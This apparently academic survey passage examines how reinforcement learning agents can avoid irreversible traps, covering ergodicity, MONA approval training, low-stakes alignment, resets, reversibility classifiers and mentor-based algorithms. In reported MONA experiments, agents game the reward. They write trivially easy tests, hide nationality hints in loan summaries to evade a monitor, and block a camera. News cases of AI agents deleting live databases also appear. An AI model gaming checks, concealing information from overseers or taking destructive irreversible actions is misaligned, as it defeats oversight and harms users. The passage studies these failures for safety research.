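An average over many short runs can also differ from the result of any single long run. Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if, at every step, the average reward over infinitely many runs equals the average over time in a single endless run. If the two averages are equal only in the limit of late steps, the process is asymptotically ergodic.

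Their main example is a betting game. An agent starts with 100 units and stakes a fraction α of its wealth in each round. The stake then grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, depending on a fair coin flip. Expected wealth after T rounds is 100 × (1 + 0.05α)ᵀ, so an agent that maximizes it stakes all its wealth in every round.

After two such rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110, but three of the four are below 100. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical agent loses about 5% per round while the average over all agents grows by 5%. After 100 rounds, the average is about 13,000 units, the median is about half a unit, and only 14% of agents have more than they started with. If agents stake a quarter of their wealth each round, the median rises to 186, because one win and one loss then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125.

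Baumann and colleagues trained PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on this game. Its policies lost wealth more slowly than staking everything, but they still ended below the starting amount. The same algorithm learned to win when the training signal was the change in a transformed version of the agent's wealth. The logarithm is a suitable transformation for this game because it turns repeated multiplication into addition. The usual average-reward objective would not have helped, because it also takes the expected value first.

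Maximizing the expected value is reasonable for someone who pools the winnings of a very large number of agents, but not for someone who gets only one result. Unlike in a trap, an agent in this game that has lost most of its wealth can still recover by staking less. Wealth also has no upper limit, so the regret bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 don't apply.

Ergodicity is also a poor test for traps. Baumann and colleagues list states that an agent can't leave, such as "destroyed", among the causes of non-ergodic rewards. This is right for early steps, since the first direct trip earns an average of 89 points across robots, while each robot's long-run average is 0. But every robot on the direct route is eventually destroyed, so at late steps the average across robots is also 0. Because ruin is certain, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic by the paper's own theorem for unichain processes.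 The two averages stay different when runs end in different places. For example, an agent that tosses a coin in the Heaven or Hell problem earns either 1 or 0 per step forever, while the average over many runs is 0.5.

### When feedback on a single step is enough

Short-horizon feedback can still be enough if the person or program providing it has already taken the future into account. The optimal action value, written Q*(s,a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If the feedback for each action equals Q*, an agent that only maximizes its next piece of feedback acts optimally. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result.

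The feedback only has to rank the actions in each state correctly, and subtracting the best action's value from the value of every action does not change their ranking. The result is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes how a program can learn this function from people's choices between pieces of behaviour, provided they prefer the behaviour with less regret. An agent can then take the action with the highest advantage.

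For the delivery robot, such feedback would be very different from the points. With 10,000 steps left, always taking the safe route is worth 40,000 points, while one direct trip followed by safe ones is worth 0.99 × (90 + 4 × 9,990) ≈ 39,650. The feedback should therefore rate the direct trip about 350 points lower, although the trip itself earns about 9 points more.

Now suppose the feedback F is off by at most δ for every action in every state. If the agent chooses a when the best action is a*, then F(s,a) is at least F(s,a*), and so

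Q*(s,a) ≥ F(s,a) − δ ≥ F(s,a*) − δ ≥ Q*(s,a*) − 2δ.

Each decision therefore loses at most 2δ, and n decisions lose at most 2δn. With discounting, the total loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

In a reversible environment with a span of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, two actions in the same state differ in value by at most 11, so the agent can't lose more than that through one wrong choice. At a trap the difference can be much larger. Suppose one action leads to 1 unit of reward per step for the next 10,000 steps and the other leads to none. If the feedback scores are about 5,000 for both actions, with the wrong one slightly ahead, the error δ is about 5,000 and the agent loses all 10,000 units it could have earned. That loss is about 2δ, the most the bound allows for a single decision.

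Feedback with a low average error can still lead to an irreversible loss. If the feedback is exact in 999,999 states and off by 5,000 in the one state where the choice is permanent, the average error is only 0.005. But δ is the largest error, which is 5,000, and an agent that has to pass through that state will lose everything. Anyone relying on approval or reward scores therefore needs to know how accurate the scores are in states where choices are permanent, and those states may be rare in the data.

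If the danger on each trip is small, a moderate error in the feedback is enough to make the robot choose the wrong one. Feedback that undervalues the safe trip by 176 points and overvalues the direct one by the same amount will make the direct trip look better. Each error is less than half a percent of the 40,000 points at stake. The robot then takes the direct trip every time until someone destroys it, and it loses about 31,000 points over 10,000 steps.

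### Training on approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method based on this kind of feedback. It aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject. Farquhar and colleagues focus mainly on multi-step hacks, where an early action prepares for a later one and may look harmless by itself.

Under MONA, the agent maximizes only the reward for its current step plus an approval score. An overseer (a person or a program) sets this score by predicting how useful the action will be later. The score must not depend on what happens afterwards. Since later rewards don't count towards the current step, training gives the agent no incentive to prepare a future hack, but it still gives the agent an incentive to make the current action look good to the overseer.

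Three experiments compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same feedback for both:

- **Writing code.** A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests. Under MONA, it received less reward in training, but its code did better on tests that the researchers had held back.
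- **Judging loans.** A model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the correct answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide hints about nationality in the wording and scored almost perfectly. The MONA agent reached about 70%.
- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid world, an agent could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. It learned to do so when it optimized over a long horizon, but not under MONA.

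These results are good evidence that the method removes one kind of incentive, but they provide no evidence about permanent losses, because every training episode began afresh. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval score correctly predicts how an expert would fare after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. So if the expert avoids traps, the agent would do no worse, but the proof needs exact predictions. With errors of up to δ, the agent can again lose 2δ at each decision.

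Approval has one advantage over a reward that arrives later, which is that an overseer who knows about the crowd can give the direct route a low score before anyone loses a robot. But an overseer who has only seen a hundred trips without incident will probably approve of the route.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, defend the focus on single steps by arguing that one action is easier to judge than a long plan and has less scope for harm. They advise designers to make steps safely smaller than any that could have an unacceptable effect. Some actions can't be divided into steps that small. A command that deletes a database is a single step, and if it is divided into keystrokes, the last one still deletes the database.

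An argument in the comments on that post depends on mistakes being reversible. One commenter worried that the agent would learn actions that impress the overseer without being useful. One of the three replied with the example of an agent that is booking a restaurant table and clicks "Menu" by mistake, with the overseer's approval. The agent can go back with its next action, so the mistake only makes it somewhat inefficient. That reply is fair for a menu, but it doesn't work for a button that permanently deletes the user's account.

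Partial foresight can also lead an overseer to approve a harmful plan. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of MONA's developers, the interviewer raises an objection that he credits to Richard Ngo. An overseer may foresee a good result without noticing the bad way in which the agent will bring it about. For example, the overseer may approve a business plan because it promises high profits, without foreseeing that the profits will come from something shady. An overseer who foresees neither the profits nor the wrongdoing has no reason to approve the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it.

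Lindner accepted that such failures are possible, but thought overseers would rarely predict a plan's result accurately while badly misjudging the path to it. He also argued that training is unlikely to find such plans if their first steps look odd to people. This is plausible for elaborate schemes, but an agent can fall into a trap without one. The direct route looks normal and leads to a real benefit on 99 trips out of 100.

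Letting the overseer observe results would correct some of these errors, but it can also give the agent a reason to manipulate those results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the agent learned to influence that model through its summaries, and the hack returned. The overseer can also observe the result of a trap only after someone has entered it. Extending the agent's horizon slightly doesn't reliably help either. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

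There is little evidence so far on learned approval scores. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval score in the box-pushing task with learned ones. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, so the low rate may only reflect short training. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, because an agent that rarely completes anything has little opportunity to hack the reward.

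### Assuming that the stakes are low

Another approach is to exclude permanent losses from the problem. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over long periods counts. These periods must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, retraining can then correct it before anything irreversible happens.

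In his formal version, U(y) is the expected value of giving output y now and behaving well at every later step, so it is a long-run action value, like Q*. Let ρ be the largest difference in U that one decision can make, and k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. The goal is to keep the system's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, to at most a constant times ρk√T.

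Suppose there are 10,000 decisions, each worth at most 1 unit. Ignoring the constant, if ρ is 10 and k is 1, the limit is 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. If retraining takes 20 decisions, the limit rises to 20,000 units, more than the total at stake, and it takes 4 million decisions to bring the limit back down to 0.1 per decision. With a trap, one decision can lose the value of all later ones, so ρ is 10,000. Even if k is 1, the limit is then a million units, a hundred times the total at stake. A longer run doesn't help, because ρ grows with the number of decisions.

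Christiano divides the problem into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes, and proposes solving the low-stakes part first because it can't be harder than the whole. He does not claim that real deployments satisfy the low-stakes assumption. If the stakes are low, the main task is to find a good objective, because retraining on new situations takes care of the rest. Dividing the problem this way is sensible for research, but solving the low-stakes part does not justify deploying a system where catastrophes are a concern. One commenter on the post, who considers the low-stakes problem largely solved, adds that many AI risk scenarios now depend on abrupt and irreversible changes, which the assumption excludes.

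The argument for retraining relies on the √T limit, which Christiano derives from a theorem about convex problems, where gradual improvement can't get stuck at a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and he gives only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour.

He also points out that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny steps that people don't understand. If each of 1,000 decisions permanently removes 0.1% of what is left, only 37% remains at the end. A reviewer who looks at any ten of these decisions sees a loss of 1%. Retraining can stop the decline only if the feedback includes the permanent part of each loss, and feedback based on short-term results leaves most of it out.

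### Deleted databases

Companies now give AI agents access to systems where a single command can do lasting damage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, April 2026) reported that Cursor, an AI coding tool, had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. No one can retrain a model that quickly, so this kind of access violates the low-stakes assumption unless the company can restore the data.

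A second case, from July, shows why a good record in testing may not carry over. According to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the AI model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, and the rest was lost for good. On a test copy, the same action might have done no harm and earned good feedback. Most learning results in this field assume that the agent can tell which state it is in, and here that assumption failed when the action was irreversible.

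A single case can prove that a failure is possible with the permissions the agent had, but not how often such failures happen, because news reports don't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Even with a complete count, one deletion in 10,000 comparable sessions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 395,000. The reports also don't show that training on short-term feedback caused the deletions, since an agent with excellent long-run judgement could destroy a live database if it believed it was working on a copy.

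## What to add when traps cannot be ruled out

A complete backup would have reduced the loss of those databases to a short interruption. Restoring a backup is a reset, an outside intervention that returns the environment to a state from which the agent can continue. Resets are usually the first remedy to consider because they make otherwise permanent mistakes reversible. If they are unavailable or too expensive, a designer can give the agent a safe policy or a list of forbidden actions, train it to recognise irreversible steps, or let it ask a mentor. No algorithm can avoid traps in general without help of this kind, as the example of the machines with swapped buttons showed.

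### Resets and simulators

Suppose replacing a broken button-machine reduces total reward by 500 units. A learner that chooses its first button at random then needs at most one replacement and loses 250 units on average, however long it runs. Without the option to replace the machine, it would lose half of all the reward on average.

In larger environments the agent has to learn to need fewer resets over time. Nguyen and Cheng (2023) prove in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* that an algorithm can do this. Their agent acts in K episodes of H steps, and each episode begins where the last one ended. If the agent enters a state that requires a reset, the episode stops and someone moves the agent to a new starting state. The agent doesn't know in advance which states require a reset.

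One approach treats the problem as a game between two learning algorithms, where the first adjusts the policy and the second adjusts a penalty for resets. If both algorithms do well, the agent's regret and its number of resets grow more slowly than the number of episodes. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the regret and the number of resets are each at most √(S³A³H⁴K), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

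For two states, two actions and ten-step episodes, the bound is 800√K. An episode contains at most one reset, so the bound gives no information until K exceeds 640,000. For ten states, ten actions and 100-step episodes, K has to exceed 10¹⁴. The bound also allows ten times as many resets when there are a hundred times as many episodes. That is tolerable if a reset means picking up a fallen robot, but much less so if it means buying a new one.

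The theorem assumes that some policy can avoid resets from every starting state that occurs. Nguyen and Cheng show that assuming this only for the first starting state isn't enough. In their counterexample, a wrong first action leads to a reset into a state where every action leads to another reset. An agent that doesn't know the environment may take that first action and then need a reset in every episode.

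The supervisor also has to recognise every bad state that the agent can't leave. Regret here is measured anew from the start of each episode, so it would barely reflect a trap the supervisor missed.

With a simulator or a disposable copy of the system, the agent can try dangerous actions without doing harm. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that can request trial runs of any policy. In a large class of multichain MDPs, the learner achieves what the paper calls active regret of order √T while requesting only about log T trial steps. Increasing T from a million to a trillion would double the number of trial steps. According to Plaut and colleagues, the regret bound also grows in proportion to the number of states and contains a parameter that depends on the environment.

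*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* names spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as tasks where a simulation may leave out some of the real dangers.

### A safe policy or a list of forbidden actions

A safe policy gives the agent a fallback. The delivery robot can always take the route that avoids the crowd and earn 4 points per step. But the policy protects the robot only while the robot follows it. To earn more, the robot has to leave the safe policy, and then it needs another reason to believe its actions are safe.

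A common approach is shielding, in which a backup policy takes over when the learner is about to enter an unsafe state. This requires the designer to specify the unsafe states, and the backup policy must take over while it can still recover. For example, a controller that can only walk may not be able to recover once the robot has started to fall.

Alternatively, the designer can set a limit on some measurable harm and let the agent learn to stay within it. Many theorems for this setting guarantee that total violations grow sublinearly. If they grow like √T, they may total about 1,000 units over a million steps. This guarantee may suffice when the harm is reversible, as when an overheated motor can cool down, but a single violation may be enough to enter a trap.

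Other theorems guarantee no violations, but Nguyen and Cheng point out that most of this work assumes every episode starts from the same distribution of states, which in practice means a reset after each episode. Work that allows arbitrary starting states tends to require more knowledge, such as knowledge of a safe action in every state. Plaut and colleagues describe two similar groups of papers. In one, the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, and in the other, it knows a fully safe policy and also gets periodic resets.

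The main weakness of such lists is that they leave dangers out. A rule against crowds does not prevent a battery from catching fire after 500 trips. If a designer forbids 99 of 100 fatal actions, a learner that tries every permitted action will still take the last one. People also know things about danger that they can't put into formal rules, which is why Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, prefers to keep a person involved in the learning.

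### Learning which steps are irreversible

An agent could also try to learn from experience which actions it can undo. In 2007, Maarja Kruusmaa and colleagues used this idea to keep robots from damaging themselves or their surroundings. Their robots had to collect examples of actions along with the actions that reversed them, which is hard in a large environment.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses ordinary records of behaviour to train a classifier that takes two observations from the same run, in shuffled order, and predicts which came first. If a vase is always whole first and broken later, the classifier becomes confident about the order, and the method treats the step from whole to broken as irreversible. For a door that is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse, the classifier's predictions stay near chance.

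An action's degree of reversibility is the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state in which the agent took it. The classifier's estimate is always at least half the probability of returning under the policy that produced the data. So if the estimate is 0.05, that policy had at most a 10% chance of returning.

A different policy might still find a way back. If the data come from a policy that gives every action a probability of at least ρ, the estimate for an action that is reversible within K steps is at least ρᴷ/2. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the paper shows a push that takes at least 17 moves to undo. For a policy choosing uniformly among four moves, ρ is 0.25, and the estimate would have to be below 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to rule out a 17-move return. No realistic amount of data can establish that, so the classifier is better at flagging actions that are hard to undo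 than at proving them permanent.

Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate in two ways. One version subtracts reward for steps that seem hard to reverse, and the other rejects such actions and draws again from the policy. They tested both:

- **Balancing a pole.** A random policy usually dropped the pole after about 20 steps. When a filter trained on those short runs rejected hard-to-reverse actions, the same random policy could keep the pole up apparently indefinitely, in a test with a limit of 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.
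- **Crossing a lawn.** An agent had to reach a goal without stepping on grass, which it would spoil for good. With the filter in place, it learned the task without spoiling any grass.
- **Sokoban.** An agent with the reward penalty learned faster than one without it and consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the set.

The filter in the lawn result got its data from a random policy that had walked around beforehand and presumably spoiled plenty of grass. The second agent's clean record depends on those earlier mistakes. This is acceptable for grass in a simulation and for any other damage that people can tolerate causing once.

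If the records contain no example of a dangerous step, no method can detect the danger from the records alone, because an environment where that step is harmless could have produced the same records. A classifier may still guess correctly if the step resembles something in the data, but this relies on the designer's assumption about which things are alike.

Another problem is that a reversibility filter can miss rare dangers. On the machine with a breakdown probability of 0.001 and no repair, the "fast" setting leaves the machine Working 999 times in 1,000, so its degree of reversibility is 0.999. A filter that rejects actions below 0.2, the threshold in the lawn experiment, would accept the fast setting every time, but after 1,000 steps on that setting the machine would have only a 37% chance of still working.

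*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) combines learned reversibility with resets and human labels. Its method, PAINT, lets the agent request a reset when it predicts that it is stuck. The person who resets it also labels which recent states were irreversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first one by binary search, which takes about 17 checks for 100,000 states.

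The agent trains a classifier on the labels and learns to assign a lower value to actions that lead to irreversible states than to any other action. On two robot-arm tasks it needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one for every 25,000 steps, which was fewer than the method by Grinsztajn and colleagues needed. In a maze, about 3,260 answers were enough to label 200,000 states. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

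These are large savings in human effort, but they come from an agent that entered irreversible states many times and had someone to rescue it. The theorem adds little assurance. If the classifier is off by at most δ in every state, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99, the loss in value is at most about 20,000δ. The highest possible value is 100, so the guarantee is empty once δ reaches about 0.005. Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may miss them, and the agent may wait a long time before asking for help.

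### An advisor who takes only safe actions

An advisor can warn the agent about dangers that nobody has recorded. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can either act itself or delegate a step to an advisor, and it observes what the advisor does. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it, and one of them must be true.

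The advisor has to be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and that in every state it has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal for an agent that looks far enough ahead. Its other actions can waste any amount of time.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis by posterior sampling and adopts the optimal policy for it.
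2. Before each action, it goes through all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor might take the action under every one of them, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. After each step it updates its beliefs and discards hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a cutoff. If it discards the one it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the same safety test, and delegates when there are none.

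Step 2 works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so anything the advisor might do is safe. The cutoff in step 3 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent delegating for a very long time.

The two machines with swapped buttons are an example with N = 2. Under the first hypothesis, button a is safe and the advisor always presses it; under the second, the same is true of b. Suppose the agent draws the first hypothesis and is about to press a. The advisor would never press a under the second hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses a, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent presses a from then on. A single delegation reduces the regret from at least T/2 on one of the machines to zero on both.

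The agent can also outperform its advisor. For example, both machines could have a third button, c, that is always safe and earns 0.5, and the advisor could press c 99% of the time and the best button 1% of the time. This advisor is sane for any ε below 0.01 and earns 0.505 per step on average. The agent delegates until the advisor first presses a or b, then earns 1 per step forever. Delegation lasts 100 steps on average and loses about 50 units of reward.

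Kosoy's general bound is much weaker than these examples. The regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and t̄ measures how costly a recoverable error can be, much like the bias span. The paper does not give the constant C. For the two-button machines, t̄ is 0, and with ε = 0.5 the product in brackets is about 177 × (1 − γ). If C were 1, the bound would reach 0.01 at an effective horizon of about 18 billion steps, although the agent in the example loses nothing at all.

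Because of the fourth root, the bound shrinks slowly as the horizon grows. Cutting it to a tenth requires a horizon 10,000 times as long, and keeping it the same with twice as many hypotheses requires a horizon more than 64 times as long. The number of delegations also grows slowly, on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so a horizon 10,000 times as long means about ten times as many delegations.

Michael Cohen commented on an early version of the result, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017). He noticed that a proof discards all states that the agent can't reach from the start, and suggested that the result covers only ergodic MDPs. This seems to be a misreading. Broken is reachable from Working, so it stays in the model even though there is no way back. The result covers traps, provided the advisor knows how to avoid them.

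### Deferring while there is something to learn

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses about a finite environment. Mentee, which Cohen and colleagues propose as an alternative to asymptotically optimal agents, considers every computable environment. It also has a list of possible mentor policies, which must include the mentor's true policy, and assigns a probability to each environment and each policy.

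Mentee decides when to defer much as Inq decides when to explore. The more it expects to learn from letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to defer. It measures learning as the change in its beliefs, in bits. It also counts what it expected to learn at recent steps, so it tends to continue a period of mentorship it has begun. When it doesn't defer, it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs.

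Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The chance of deferring goes to zero because Mentee has only a limited amount to learn. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely possibilities, its uncertainty is ten bits, so it can expect at most 100 separate periods of mentorship that each teach it a tenth of a bit. The theorem about value requires a bounded effective horizon, which a fixed discount factor provides.

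Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee covers only how well the agent does from the situation it has reached, so it can hold for an agent in a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still destroy itself if it acts on its own beliefs and they are wrong.

The swapped buttons show how easily this can happen. Suppose Mentee considers only the two machines and two mentor policies, "always a" and "always b", all equally likely. One step of mentorship would teach it two bits, one about the machine and one about the mentor. With the setting Cohen and colleagues used in their experiment, Mentee has only about an 11% chance of deferring at the first step. Otherwise it presses a button itself, so the chance of an immediate breakdown, averaged over the two machines, is 44%. A higher setting would make it defer more often, but Mentee has no rule requiring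 it to ask before taking an untested action.

Mentee nevertheless did well in their experiment. The agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

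The set-up probably helped Mentee avoid traps. Mentee initially believed that every unexplored cell had a one-in-four chance of containing a trap, and the penalty for a trap was far larger than the reward a dispenser could yield, so it had good reason to stay out of cells its mentor hadn't visited. The result shows that a mentor can make up for a cautious agent's lack of exploration, but the experiment didn't test an agent whose initial beliefs leave out traps.

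Cohen and colleagues also consider a mentor who lets the agent act and only blocks dangerous actions. They regard this as the better solution if the mentor can recognise every danger in time, because it interferes less. But people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent began one. A mentor with a veto therefore has to understand what the agent is doing, which isn't necessary if the mentor acts in the agent's place and behaves safely.

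### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A self-driving car never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it can't learn what to do in each state separately. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar states, which they call local generalization. They represent each state as a point in n-dimensional space. Specifically, they assume that if the mentor took some action in state s′, then taking it in state s is worse than the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between the two states.

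Their example is a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm normally carry a similar risk of cancer, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail for a description based on size alone, and the agent would need a description that represents the two cases as less similar.

The agent predicts what the mentor would do in the current state. It then checks the earlier states where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar. If the mentor took the predicted action in one that is within a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)) of the current state, the agent follows its prediction. Otherwise it asks for help again. It also asks at random steps to improve its predictions, and it never needs to observe a reward.

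The proof has three stages, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem:

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** There are algorithms that make few prediction errors if they learn the mentor's choice after every step. An agent that learns it at only k of T steps, chosen at random, makes at most about T/k times as many errors as such an algorithm would make in k steps.
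2. **From few errors to little danger.** In a familiar state, the mentor has taken the predicted action somewhere nearby. Even a wrong prediction therefore adds at most L times the distance limit to the chance of a catastrophe.
3. **From little danger to low regret.** Suppose the errors add at most r to the total chance of going somewhere the mentor would not have gone. This costs at most r per step, or rT over the run, and the wrong actions themselves cost at most another r. Regret is therefore at most (T + 1)r.

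With a million steps and one dimension, the agent asks at about 32,000 random steps, and the first stage gives about 32 errors, leaving out constants and logarithms. The distance limit is 0.001, so the total added danger is about 0.032 and regret is about 32,000.

In general, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks are therefore both roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)).

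| Dimensions n | Factor at T = 1 million | Steps until the factor is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |

These factors leave out another multiplier in the regret bound, L × (d log T + 1/σ), where d measures the complexity of the policies the mentor might be following and σ measures how evenly new states are spread. Even if L, d and σ are all 1, this multiplier is about 15 at a million steps. The bound on average regret is then 0.47 in one dimension and nearly 8 in ten dimensions, which is uninformative because rewards are at most 1.

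The slow rate comes from having to cover an n-dimensional space with examples. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier result by Ortner and Ryabko for infinite state spaces without traps has the same exponent. They say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

The algorithm also needs to measure distances between states perfectly. In practice this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. If the detector misses the one feature that makes a situation dangerous, the agent will treat it as familiar and won't ask for help.

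| | Kosoy's agent | Mentee | Plaut and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Finite, one of N known hypotheses | Any computable environment | Infinitely many states, each a point in n dimensions |
| Benchmark | Best policy from the start | Mentor, from the agent's current situation | Mentor, from the start |
| What the mentor must never do | Take an action that lowers the best long-run value | Nothing, for the theorems; cause a disaster, for exploration to be safe | Depart from a fixed rule of a known type |
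| Can a computer run it? | Yes, for a short list of hypotheses | Only in approximation | In principle, but at great cost |

Kosoy's guarantee is the only one in the table that compares the agent with the best policy, but it also requires the most from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes bad decisions, even fatal ones, but guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as that mentor. The mentor's performance is probably the most relevant benchmark for a designer with a competent but imperfect human supervisor, although the agent must ask prohibitively many questions unless a few numbers can describe the situation.

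### Mentors who make mistakes

Real advisors sometimes make mistakes. Kosoy wrote in 2017 that even a relaxed version of the sanity condition was unrealistic for humans. The relaxed version lets the advisor become unreliable in some "corrupt" states, as long as it never leads the agent into one. Kosoy was mainly interested in using AI to prevent catastrophes, and assuming an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe removes much of that problem.

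The advisor in Kosoy's earlier work was more likely to choose better actions but could choose any action. In an online discussion of that work, a reader objected that such an advisor will sometimes choose an action that leads to a trap. The agent then has a positive probability of ending up in the trap, and its regret grows linearly.

Kosoy replied that this would be true of a fixed policy run for longer and longer, but that the theorem concerns policies chosen for a given horizon t. The agent and the advisor behave differently when t is larger, and the probability p(t) of entering a trap goes to zero as t grows. The expected loss is about p(t) × t, which can be sublinear. If p(t) is 1/√t, for example, the chance of a trap is 1% for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1% for a run of a million. The expected losses are 100 and 1,000 units, or 0.01 and 0.001 per step.

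The reply is mathematically sound, but it requires an advisor who becomes more careful as the stakes rise. An advisor who weighs each action by its consequences would do so, since a trap does more harm in a longer run, but a tired human supervisor may not become more careful.

Suppose the supervisor makes a fatal mistake in one delegation out of 1,000. The chance of at least one fatal mistake is about 10% over 100 delegations and 63% over 1,000. To keep that chance at 1% over 1,000 delegations, the error rate must be no higher than about 1 in 100,000. Confirming that rate by the 3/n rule for clean records would take about 300,000 comparable decisions without a fatal mistake.

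An imperfect mentor is still far better than none. On the machines with swapped buttons, a mentor who presses the wrong button 1% of the time reduces the expected loss from half of all reward to a hundredth. The loss still grows linearly with time, so both cases count as failures under the usual theory, but the difference would matter to a designer.

The mentor's mistakes can do further damage if the agent generalizes from them. Plaut and colleagues' agent stores the mentor's answers and uses them to decide which actions are familiar, so one wrong answer could make the wrong action pass as familiar in every nearby state for the rest of the run. Their proof assumes that the mentor always follows the same rule, which excludes this possibility.

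The horizon also matters for their algorithm, which uses the horizon T to set its distance limit and its number of questions. They say a standard technique removes the need to know T in advance. The algorithm runs for a short period, then restarts for periods that are each twice as long as the last. This works for ordinary regret, where the early losses soon become negligible, but it doesn't appear to work for traps. The first short periods use a loose distance limit, and the danger they add stays the same however long the agent runs afterwards. An operator who doesn't know how long the agent will run should therefore choose a long first period and accept more questions at the start.

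Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn caution from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning. Cohen and colleagues make a similar comparison with childhood, when parents try to make sure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. Neither paper gives a theorem for this kind of learning, which would depend on the smaller accidents resembling the fatal ones.
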